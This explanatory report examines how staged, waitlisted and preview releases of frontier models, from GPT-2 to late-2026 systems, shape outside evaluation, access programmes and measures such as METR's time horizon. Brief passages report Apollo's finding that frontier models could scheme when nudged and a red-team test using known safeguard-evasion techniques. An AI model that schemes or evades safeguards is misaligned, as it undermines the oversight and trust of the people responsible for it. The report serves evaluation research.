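# Staged and Waitlisted Access to Frontier Language Models and Its Effect on Outside Evaluation

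## What staged access is and who counts as an outside evaluator

Staged access means releasing an AI model in stages to people outside the company that built it, instead of to everyone at once. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI made the practice widely known in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. Developers adopt staged access mainly to limit misuse, but it also determines which outsiders can test a model, how early, and how closely. Anyone without access has only the company's own account of the model.

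### Models, weights and APIs

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model may split into "com", "put" and "ation". A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. GPT-2 models ranged from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Checkpoints are versions of the model that the developer saves during training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on a small and specialised set of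 examples.

A model's weights are a file that can be copied. Anyone who has the file, and hardware large enough to run it, can retrain the model or remove its refusals without the developer knowing. Most frontier developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and offer an API, an online interface through which users send requests and receive answers. Unlike a chat window, an API lets a researcher automate thousands of requests and, often, adjust how the model picks its words. The developer can log the requests, cap their number and cut a user off. Sharing weights with a selected group gives the developer much less control because recipients can pass the file on, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) points out. Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first and release the weights later, but someone leaked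 the weights after 12 days.

### The steps of release

A model that went through every step would do so in roughly this order.

1. Internal use comes first. The developer's own staff put the model to work, often long before anyone else sees it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) places some of the most severe risks at this step, which tests of the finished model come too late to catch.
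2. In pre-release testing, or pre-release evaluation, chosen outsiders examine the model before the public can use it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.
3. A limited preview puts the model in the hands of selected organisations for real work. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which went to cyber defenders and providers of critical software under the name Project Glasswing.
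4. With a waitlist, anyone may apply, and the developer admits applicants in an order it chooses.
5. Trusted access gives vetted users a model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic planned such a programme for a small number of biologists, who would get its model Claude Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on.
6. General availability is the point at which anyone in a supported country can sign up and use the model.
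7. Open weights means that anyone can download the model itself. GPT-2 ended here. The strongest models of 2026 stop short of it.
8. Withdrawal reverses the earlier steps. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts how the company suspended two models for all users on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, when a US export-control order took effect, and restored access from 1 July. Only a model behind an API allows this, since nobody can recall a file that strangers have downloaded.

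Real launches skip steps, merge them and change their order. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to its Glasswing partners. The trusted access programme for biologists was planned for the following weeks, so for that model step five came after step six.

### Three meanings of "staged release"

In 2019 the stages were model sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions tended to write more coherently, so OpenAI could study how people used a weak version before deciding whether to release a stronger one. In the spring of 2019, outsiders could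 examine a complete model, including its weights, but not the larger model that OpenAI was worried about.

Developers now more often stage access by number of users, giving the same model to more people over time. They hope a small group of careful users will find problems before millions of less careful people use the model. Under this approach, an outsider either has access to the strong model or has no access at all.

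Staging by level of safeguards gives everyone access to a model but restricts some users more than others. The main tool is the safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests or answers and blocks or redirects them. Redirecting usually means fallback, in which a different and generally weaker model handles the flagged request. The public gets the model with its classifiers on, and vetted users get it with some of them switched off. GPT-2's staged release had a final stage, but a developer can continue this arrangement for as long as it thinks the less restricted version is dangerous.

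The three are often conflated in the literature. Solaiman's gradient of release, which runs from fully closed to fully open, has a single level for "gradual/staged" access, with GPT-2 as its example. That was reasonable in 2023, but it does not help much with a model that is public on most subjects and closed on a few.

In this report, staged release means making a model available in steps, by size, group of users, or level of safeguards. Some cases do not fit this definition neatly.

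Claude Mythos Preview, a paid preview for security firms, was staged by group of users. It was priced at more than twice the later price of Mythos 5 ($10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens), but paying was not enough to get access, because Anthropic chose the customers. Anthropic had also said that it hoped eventually to offer abilities of that level to all its users. If it had never meant to widen access, "restricted product" would be the better name.

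Fable 5 is harder to classify because it is public, but some questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, so for most people the new model was generally available. A virologist or a security researcher would reasonably disagree, because their work falls within the affected subjects. It seems best to treat general availability as something that can come subject by subject, and to count the subjects still restricted as staged by safeguards.

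The subscription rollout of the same model, Fable 5, probably falls outside the definition, because anyone could buy the model through the API from the first day. Anthropic expected more demand than its computers could serve, so it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra for it until it had enough capacity to include it again. This plan rationed access by price, whereas a waitlist would count as staging even if scarce computing capacity were its only cause, since the people on it could not test the model.

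### Who counts as outside

An outside evaluator is a person or body not employed by the developer that tests its model. This definition is deliberately loose and covers people with very different amounts of freedom. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar for *independent* evaluation: evaluators must be able to use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and to communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing and model access. Much current work falls short of that standard. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. This suggests judging an evaluator's independence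 by who pays, who chooses the questions, and who decides on publication.

Academics vary widely on these three tests. A professor who buys API access to a public model with university money, picks the topic and publishes the result passes all three. The universities that studied the unreleased GPT-2 models in 2019 got a free licence from OpenAI, but it limited each university to a list of approved uses and required OpenAI's written approval before publication, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. They had more access than the professor but less freedom to publish, a trade-off that recurs throughout this subject.

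METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, is largely financially independent of AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it does use large amounts of free tokens that the companies provide. It has only partial control over what it publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them.

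Government institutes are publicly funded and can set their own agenda. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists misuse, effects on individuals and society, and autonomous systems as its priorities. But official status does not guarantee control over a test. Adan and colleagues examined a 2025 joint exercise by several national institutes. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and the published record does not show that Kenya ran any models.

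Hired testers fail all three tests, or come close. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could break its safeguards and hired specialist firms to attack them. Anthropic paid for the work, set the question and announced the results, attributing one of the most favourable only to "one of our external partners". Such work can still be excellent, and testers whose pay depends on finding holes have good reason to look for them, but readers cannot check it. Early customers test the model on their own business problems. The payments company Stripe, for example, reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change to Stripe's code that would have taken a team over two months. Anthropic published what it called a selection of such feedback, and customers mostly measure whether a model is useful, not whether it is dangerous.

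The three tests don't cover whether the evaluator will be given access again. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long survey from 2021, raised the worry that auditors might expect to lose early access if they shared unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board, rather than the developer, should choose who gets early access.

Since autumn 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, on the principle that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that these fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. An evaluator who works inside a company can still count as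 an outsider, depending on the terms of the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides settle access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot narrow them if the evaluator starts investigating something worrying.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Evaluators test for different things, and a result of one sort makes poor evidence for another.

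A capability test measures what a model can do. Its result depends on elicitation, the effort to get the model to perform as well as it can. When elicitation is weak, the likely error is a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous ability the model has.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal its users did not intend). Propensity is harder to separate from capability than it seems. In 2024 Apollo found that several frontier models could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. This demonstrated a capability but did not establish how often a model would scheme without the nudge.

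A safeguard test measures what gets through the developer's defences. In one such test, the unnamed partner mentioned above sent Fable 5 harmful single requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known techniques for evading safeguards. The model complied with none of the requests.

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers' own procedures usually have one stage for capabilities and another for mitigations, which include safeguards. This scheme has no separate stage for propensity.

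Anthropic's launch figures show how mistaking a safeguard result for a capability result can make a capable model look harmless. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks when the classifiers were set to block flagged requests. The classifiers explain that result, since Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. The result is also only modest evidence that the safeguards work, because nobody in those runs was trying to get around them.

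### Five features of access

What an outsider can find out depends heavily on the terms of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates three aspects: access to the model, information about it, and time. For staged release, two more are worth adding, admission and version.

Admission is whether an evaluator gets access, and at which stage. Depth is how much of the model they can see and change. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited extras, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, or a view of some of its internal values. White-box access lets them see all the internal values and retrain the model, including by fine-tuning.

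Outside evaluators' access varies in which checkpoint they test, which safeguards are switched on, and whether that version stays available long enough for someone else to repeat the work. It also varies in how much time they get before release, which ranges from none to more than 20 working days in the survey by Charnock and colleagues.

Information is what the developer tells the evaluator about training data, internal test results and safeguards. Developers publish some of these details in the system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and never disclose others. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed often could not explain what they had observed in a model because they did not know how its developer had built or trained it.

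## How models grew from GPT-2 to 2026, and how long outsiders waited

In 2019 the best language models could write a few coherent paragraphs. The best models of late 2026 can finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day. Over those years developers published less and less about the size of their models. The wait between announcing a model and opening it to everyone was nine months for GPT-2 and 17 months for GPT-3. Between 2023 and 2025 there was often no wait, but waits of days or weeks returned in 2026.

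### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-2 could continue a text coherently for several paragraphs. Solaiman and colleagues describe a collection of outputs from all four sizes of the model, which OpenAI published in May 2019, six months before it released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers could use the collection to train detectors of machine-written text or to look for bias, but they couldn't yet give the largest model their own prompts.

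The published sizes helped too, because an outsider could test the smaller models and guess how the largest would perform. When researchers at Cornell University asked readers how credible GPT-2's news stories were, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 1.5-billion version 6.91. Most of that gain came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI released in August, so on this measure at least, people who waited until November for the largest version missed little.

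OpenAI's paper of 28 May 2020 described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. It could pick up a new task, such as translation, from a handful of examples in the request, with no further training. In one of the paper's experiments, readers trying to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI did not release the weights, but opened an API with a waitlist on 11 June 2020. It removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021, crediting progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Tens of thousands of developers were using its platform by then, so many applicants had waited much less than 17 months.

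GPT-4, announced on 14 March 2023, could take images as well as text and did well on professional exams, including a simulated bar exam on which OpenAI placed it in the top tenth of test takers. Eric Martínez later recalculated that ranking using other data on test takers and put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile. OpenAI published no parameter count. ChatGPT subscribers could use the model on the day of the announcement, but the API had a waitlist until 6 July, when OpenAI opened it to existing paying developers. Anyone who needed the API to run thousands of automated tests might therefore have had to wait almost four months longer than ChatGPT subscribers.

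### The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right and works best where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first to become widely known. OpenAI launched a preview version on 12 September 2024 and reported that o1 had scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad, against 13% for the earlier GPT-4o. The 83% came from a stronger version that OpenAI had not yet released, while the preview available that day scored 57%.

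OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, invited safety researchers to apply for early access, and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. GPT-5 opened to ChatGPT users on its launch day, 7 August 2025.

OpenAI disclosed no parameter counts for these models. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed the count for its reasoning model R1, whose weights it published in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

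### The models of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, brought a jump in cybersecurity capability. Anthropic says models of this class excel at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and it gave the risk from that ability as its reason for limiting the preview to a small group.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. Anthropic reported that both could work on their own for longer than any earlier Claude model. Using only screen images, Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, which earlier Claude models had struggled to play even with helper tools. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos to those from Opus-class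 models about 80% of the time.

Fable 5's fallback kept most outsiders from checking the biology results. The best outside support came by chance, when a laboratory working independently on the same problem corroborated one Mythos hypothesis, about a protein in *E. coli*.

*Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, lists the two models' parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

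OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol, the strongest, has a mode that delegates work to several agents at once, and it set a record on a test of command-line programming, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026). At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave access only to a small group of partners. The company did not want this to become routine, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes its complaint that such a process "keeps the best tools from users". OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days after the preview, on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

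GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, works directly inside professional software. In OpenAI's demonstrations, it laid out a circuit board and drafted a tax return. It also helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers, and OpenAI said it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The only disclosure about scale, reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), was that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) in its largest training run to date.

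OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations first and to ChatGPT Plus subscribers a day later. Notebookcheck found that Plus subscribers could use it only in OpenAI's tools for longer jobs and for programming. Using Astra in the ordinary chat window required the more expensive Pro plan. About a week after launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) listed the model as available through the API too.

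The newest models in this history are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based much of that judgement on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. NanoGPT is a small program that trains language models and can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. METR also relied on information from Anthropic. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was unsure.

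Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied for first on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

| Model | Announced | First outside access | General availability | Disclosed scale | One measured ability |
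|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | February 2019 (smallest size) | November 2019 (largest size) | 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters | Readers rated the largest version's news stories 6.91 out of 10 for credibility |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 11 June 2020 (API with waitlist) | 18 November 2021 | 175 billion parameters | Readers told its news articles from human ones 52% of the time |
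| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 2022 (invited testers) | 14 March 2023 in ChatGPT; from 6 July 2023 in the API | None | Top tenth on a simulated bar exam, by OpenAI's reckoning |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | Before launch (testers) | 12 September 2024 (preview version) | None | 83% on an olympiad qualifying exam; 57% for the preview |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | By early 2025 (safety researchers) | 16 April 2025 | None | Time horizon of about an hour and a half |
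| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Before launch (testers) | 7 August 2025 | None | Time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | By 7 April 2026 (Glasswing partners) | None; Fable 5 followed on 9 June 2026 | None | Time horizon near or beyond the limit of METR's tasks at the time |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Before launch (customers and testers) | 9 June 2026, except on restricted subjects | None | Four points above the next model on the Artificial Analysis index, with fallback on |
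| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | By 26 June 2026 (approved partners) | 9 July 2026 | None | Best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | By 3 September 2026 (selected organisations) | From 4 September 2026, product by product | Over 100,000 GPUs; no parameter count | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | By 23 September 2026 (METR, on Mythos 5.2) | November 2026 | None | Joint top of Epoch AI's capabilities index |

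The best-known wait of 2026 is the 63 days between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but that figure slightly understates it because Fable 5 was then suspended. Counted to 1 July, when Fable 5 returned, the wait was 85 days.

### Why developers stopped publishing sizes

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 broke with earlier practice by withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models. A rival could use the parameter count to estimate the cost of building a similar model, so the commercial reason is easy to believe. The safety reason is stronger for details of the training method than for the parameter count, since nobody can rebuild GPT-4 from the count alone.

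Parameter count had also become less informative. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more text than usual. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute. Models such as DeepSeek's R1 use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Reasoning models improve when they use more computation on each answer, which the parameter count doesn't reflect.

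Outsiders still lost the ability to extrapolate from smaller models to a larger one they lacked, as they could in 2019 by comparing GPT-2's sizes. In June 2026 OpenAI said that Terra performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price, but price is a poor guide to size, and nobody outside could plot Terra and Luna on a curve leading up to Sol.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

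Epoch AI estimates the training compute of models whose developers don't disclose it. With a known size and amount of training text, the sum is simple. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

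OpenAI's own figure was 3.14 × 10²³.

Without those two numbers, Epoch can estimate the total operations from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the training run. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives only the number of chips, 100,000. As an illustration with invented figures for the other three, suppose each chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-day run at 25% of top speed would take about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a 120-day run at 50% would take about 1.0 × 10²⁷. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, but the estimates differ eightfold.

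Epoch sometimes falls back on a third method, inferring a model's compute from its test scores. The method only works if someone can test the model. It also assumes that the developer got about as much ability from its compute as other developers did, so the estimate can't show whether a model is good because it is large or because its developer found a better way to train it.

Epoch labels its estimates by confidence. It expects those marked "confident" to be right within a factor of three, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Its estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 65 times GPT-3's. That gap is large enough to show that GPT-4 took much more computation than GPT-3, despite the uncertainty. A factor of two is too small a gap to rank two models whose developers haven't disclosed the computation used.

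### METR's time horizon

Model sizes are secret and older tests are too easy for new models, so one of the most widely used measures of progress is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a model will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%.

METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

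P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h / t)))

where P is the chance of success, t the time a human needs, h the 50% horizon, and s a number for how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is exactly 50%. With an invented s of 0.7, P reaches 80% on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours would be 80% reliable only on tasks of just under seven hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task a model can manage, though people often take it for the time the model can work by itself. Models usually finish tasks much faster than humans. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

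METR originally estimated a time horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, nine seconds for GPT-3 and five minutes for GPT-4. The frontier time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The evidence for the early part of this trend is thin, since METR (2026) did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when it enlarged its set of tasks.

By spring 2026 the set had too few tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore added longer and harder tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The finding of fast recent growth is probably reliable,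 but the 27-hour figure is less so. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, points out that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because few people have been timed doing them.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzed METR's older data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the humans' failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

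### What a wait amounts to, in doublings

If horizons double every d months, then over a wait of w months they grow by a factor of 2^(w/d).

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the 63 days (about 2.1 months) from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 cover about 0.6 of a doubling, or growth by a factor of about 1.5. A wait of 17 months, like GPT-3's, would cover about 4.7 doublings, or a factor of about 26.

These factors describe the frontier as a whole. The model that outsiders are waiting for doesn't improve unless its developer updates it. If the trend holds, when outsiders get a model after 63 days, the best models already have a horizon one and a half times as long as that model's. After 17 months, the model would be far behind the frontier.

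The factor of 26 assumes a wait as long as GPT-3's at today's pace of growth. Growth was slower during GPT-3's actual wait of 525 days, with about 2.7 doublings, for a factor of about six. The 17-month factor of 26 is also sensitive to the doubling time. If the estimate of 3.6 months were off by 10%, that factor could be anything from about 20 to 38, while the 63-day factor would hardly change.

Over a 63-day wait, the trend predicts growth by a factor of about 1.5, which is smaller than the error on a single measurement. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Progress is also uneven, so someone who waits 63 days may miss nothing or a whole generation of models. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months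 after Opus 4.5 and more than doubled its horizon of about five hours, while the trend would have predicted a factor of about 1.6.

The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly each time the time a person needs for a task doubles. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the range current models have reached, difficulty rose fairly steadily, so comparing time horizons by their ratios is less misleading for these models than it would have been for GPT-4.

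The largest reservation is that progress varies by the kind of task. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have focused their training. METR's November update also included work that needs judgement, such as designing evaluations. METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models came closer than those of a year before. Outsiders can learn very little from a doubling time for software tasks about how a model handles a suicidal teenager or whether it flatters its users.

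Models' time horizons are also shorter on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some of that gap probably comes from the people being timed. METR's testers start without knowing the code, while a company's own staff know it and finish sooner, so the same task counts as shorter. This seems unlikely to explain a factor of 33. But how much a wait for access matters depends on how fast models improve, and they can improve quickly even if they are far less useful than their horizons suggest.

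The table counts from the announcement, so it leaves out the time before it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before announcing it. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, and it published them 47 days later, on 9 November. At the current pace of growth, that delay alone corresponds to a factor of about 1.3.

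## Who is let in, and what those left out do instead

During most of the waits described above, some outsiders already had access to the model. They got it through one of four routes, which differ in what an applicant must show and how easily the developer can refuse them.

In a queue, everyone eligible eventually gets access without having to justify a project. In a selective application, applicants explain what they want to do with the model, and the developer may reject most of them. Under a contract, the developer and evaluator agree beforehand on what the evaluator will test, what stays confidential and who may publish, as Anthropic and METR did for the assessment of October 2026. Admission to a vetted partner programme depends mainly on whether the applicant is a real organisation, what it is responsible for, and how well it protects its accounts. The customers whom the US government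 approved for early access to GPT-5.6 were admitted through a version of this process.

Real programmes combine these routes. OpenAI's bio bug bounty rewards outsiders for finding holes in its biology safeguards. To join, testers submit a short application with their name, affiliation and experience, then sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. A waitlist can also involve selection, because a developer that chooses the order can keep some people waiting indefinitely.

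### GPT-3's waitlist as a filter

OpenAI opened GPT-3's API in June 2020 as a private beta that anyone could ask to join. It ran a separate programme for academics who wanted to study misuse. OpenAI (2020) reported that by September this programme had "tens of thousands of applicants". The company was starting with "a very limited number of researchers" and prioritised applications on fairness and representation (how the model treats and portrays different groups of people).

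OpenAI named the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI as three institutions that already had results. At Middlebury, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse found that GPT-3 could imitate the writing of several extremist movements after seeing a few examples, and did so much better than GPT-2. Researchers at the other two built RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings taken from the web. They found that language models, including GPT-3, sometimes continued even harmless-looking openings with abusive text.

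OpenAI was screening researchers by subject, but evidently not for friendliness, since neither result flattered the company. Middlebury's project falls outside the stated priority, but Middlebury had been in the beta since June. A researcher studying how often GPT-3 invented medical facts had a worse chance of admission than one studying bias, however good the proposal. OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 had already discussed the model's biases. When a developer admits people by subject, outside findings concentrate on subjects the developer was already examining, and readers of the published research can easily mistake the gaps for an absence of problems.

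### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer researchers now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have standing programmes for researchers. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists eight areas of interest, including economic effects and how people could misuse its systems. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* limits the programme to safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Google prefers subjects such as evaluation methods, robotics and scientific discovery but welcomes others, according to *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

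| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for a year | $1,000 of API credits, rarely more | API credits and higher usage limits |
| Who can apply | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers on AI safety and alignment | Academic faculty, staff and PhD students |
| Decisions | Every three months | Monthly | Monthly |
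| Ground for choosing | Fit with the programme's research priorities, after a fraud check | Fit with Anthropic's priorities; it may reject for any reason | Google's discretion, which also covers removal |

Credits make testing cheaper, which matters to a PhD student, but they don't give anyone earlier access to a new model. OpenAI's credits work only on its public models. Anthropic also excludes non-public models, which it reserves for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". It gets thousands of applications a month and doesn't reply to the unsuccessful ones.

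*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described similar silence from the programmes of the time, and "a strong impression" among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. That evidence is thin, because it comes from informal conversations among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do this kind of research. But a company that never explains its rejections can't easily show that the impression is wrong.

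A much larger offer came in July 2026, when OpenAI promised 100,000 academics free access through 2027 to its most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Each can invite four collaborators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The programme is meant to speed up research by scientists, mathematicians and engineers at institutions that OpenAI selects. Some of them will surely notice flaws in the models, but a chemist who uses a model to plan experiments isn't testing it systematically.

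### Project Glasswing and the programme that followed

Project Glasswing gave its members access to a frontier model that the public could not use, which no researcher programme offered. Its 11 launch partners were five large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services), the network and chip suppliers Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and the company committed up to $100 million in credits, equal to 100,000 of its $1,000 research grants.

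On 2 June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. (TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* gives about 150 as the total since April, apparently by counting only the new ones.) Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose these organisations because a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet security requirements before they got the model.

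Those criteria make sense for defending software but are poor for learning about the model, and no university or AI evaluator appears among the named launch partners. It is hard to check who joined later because Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic did say it would prioritise "safety testers", infrastructure providers and maintainers of open-source software in future expansions.

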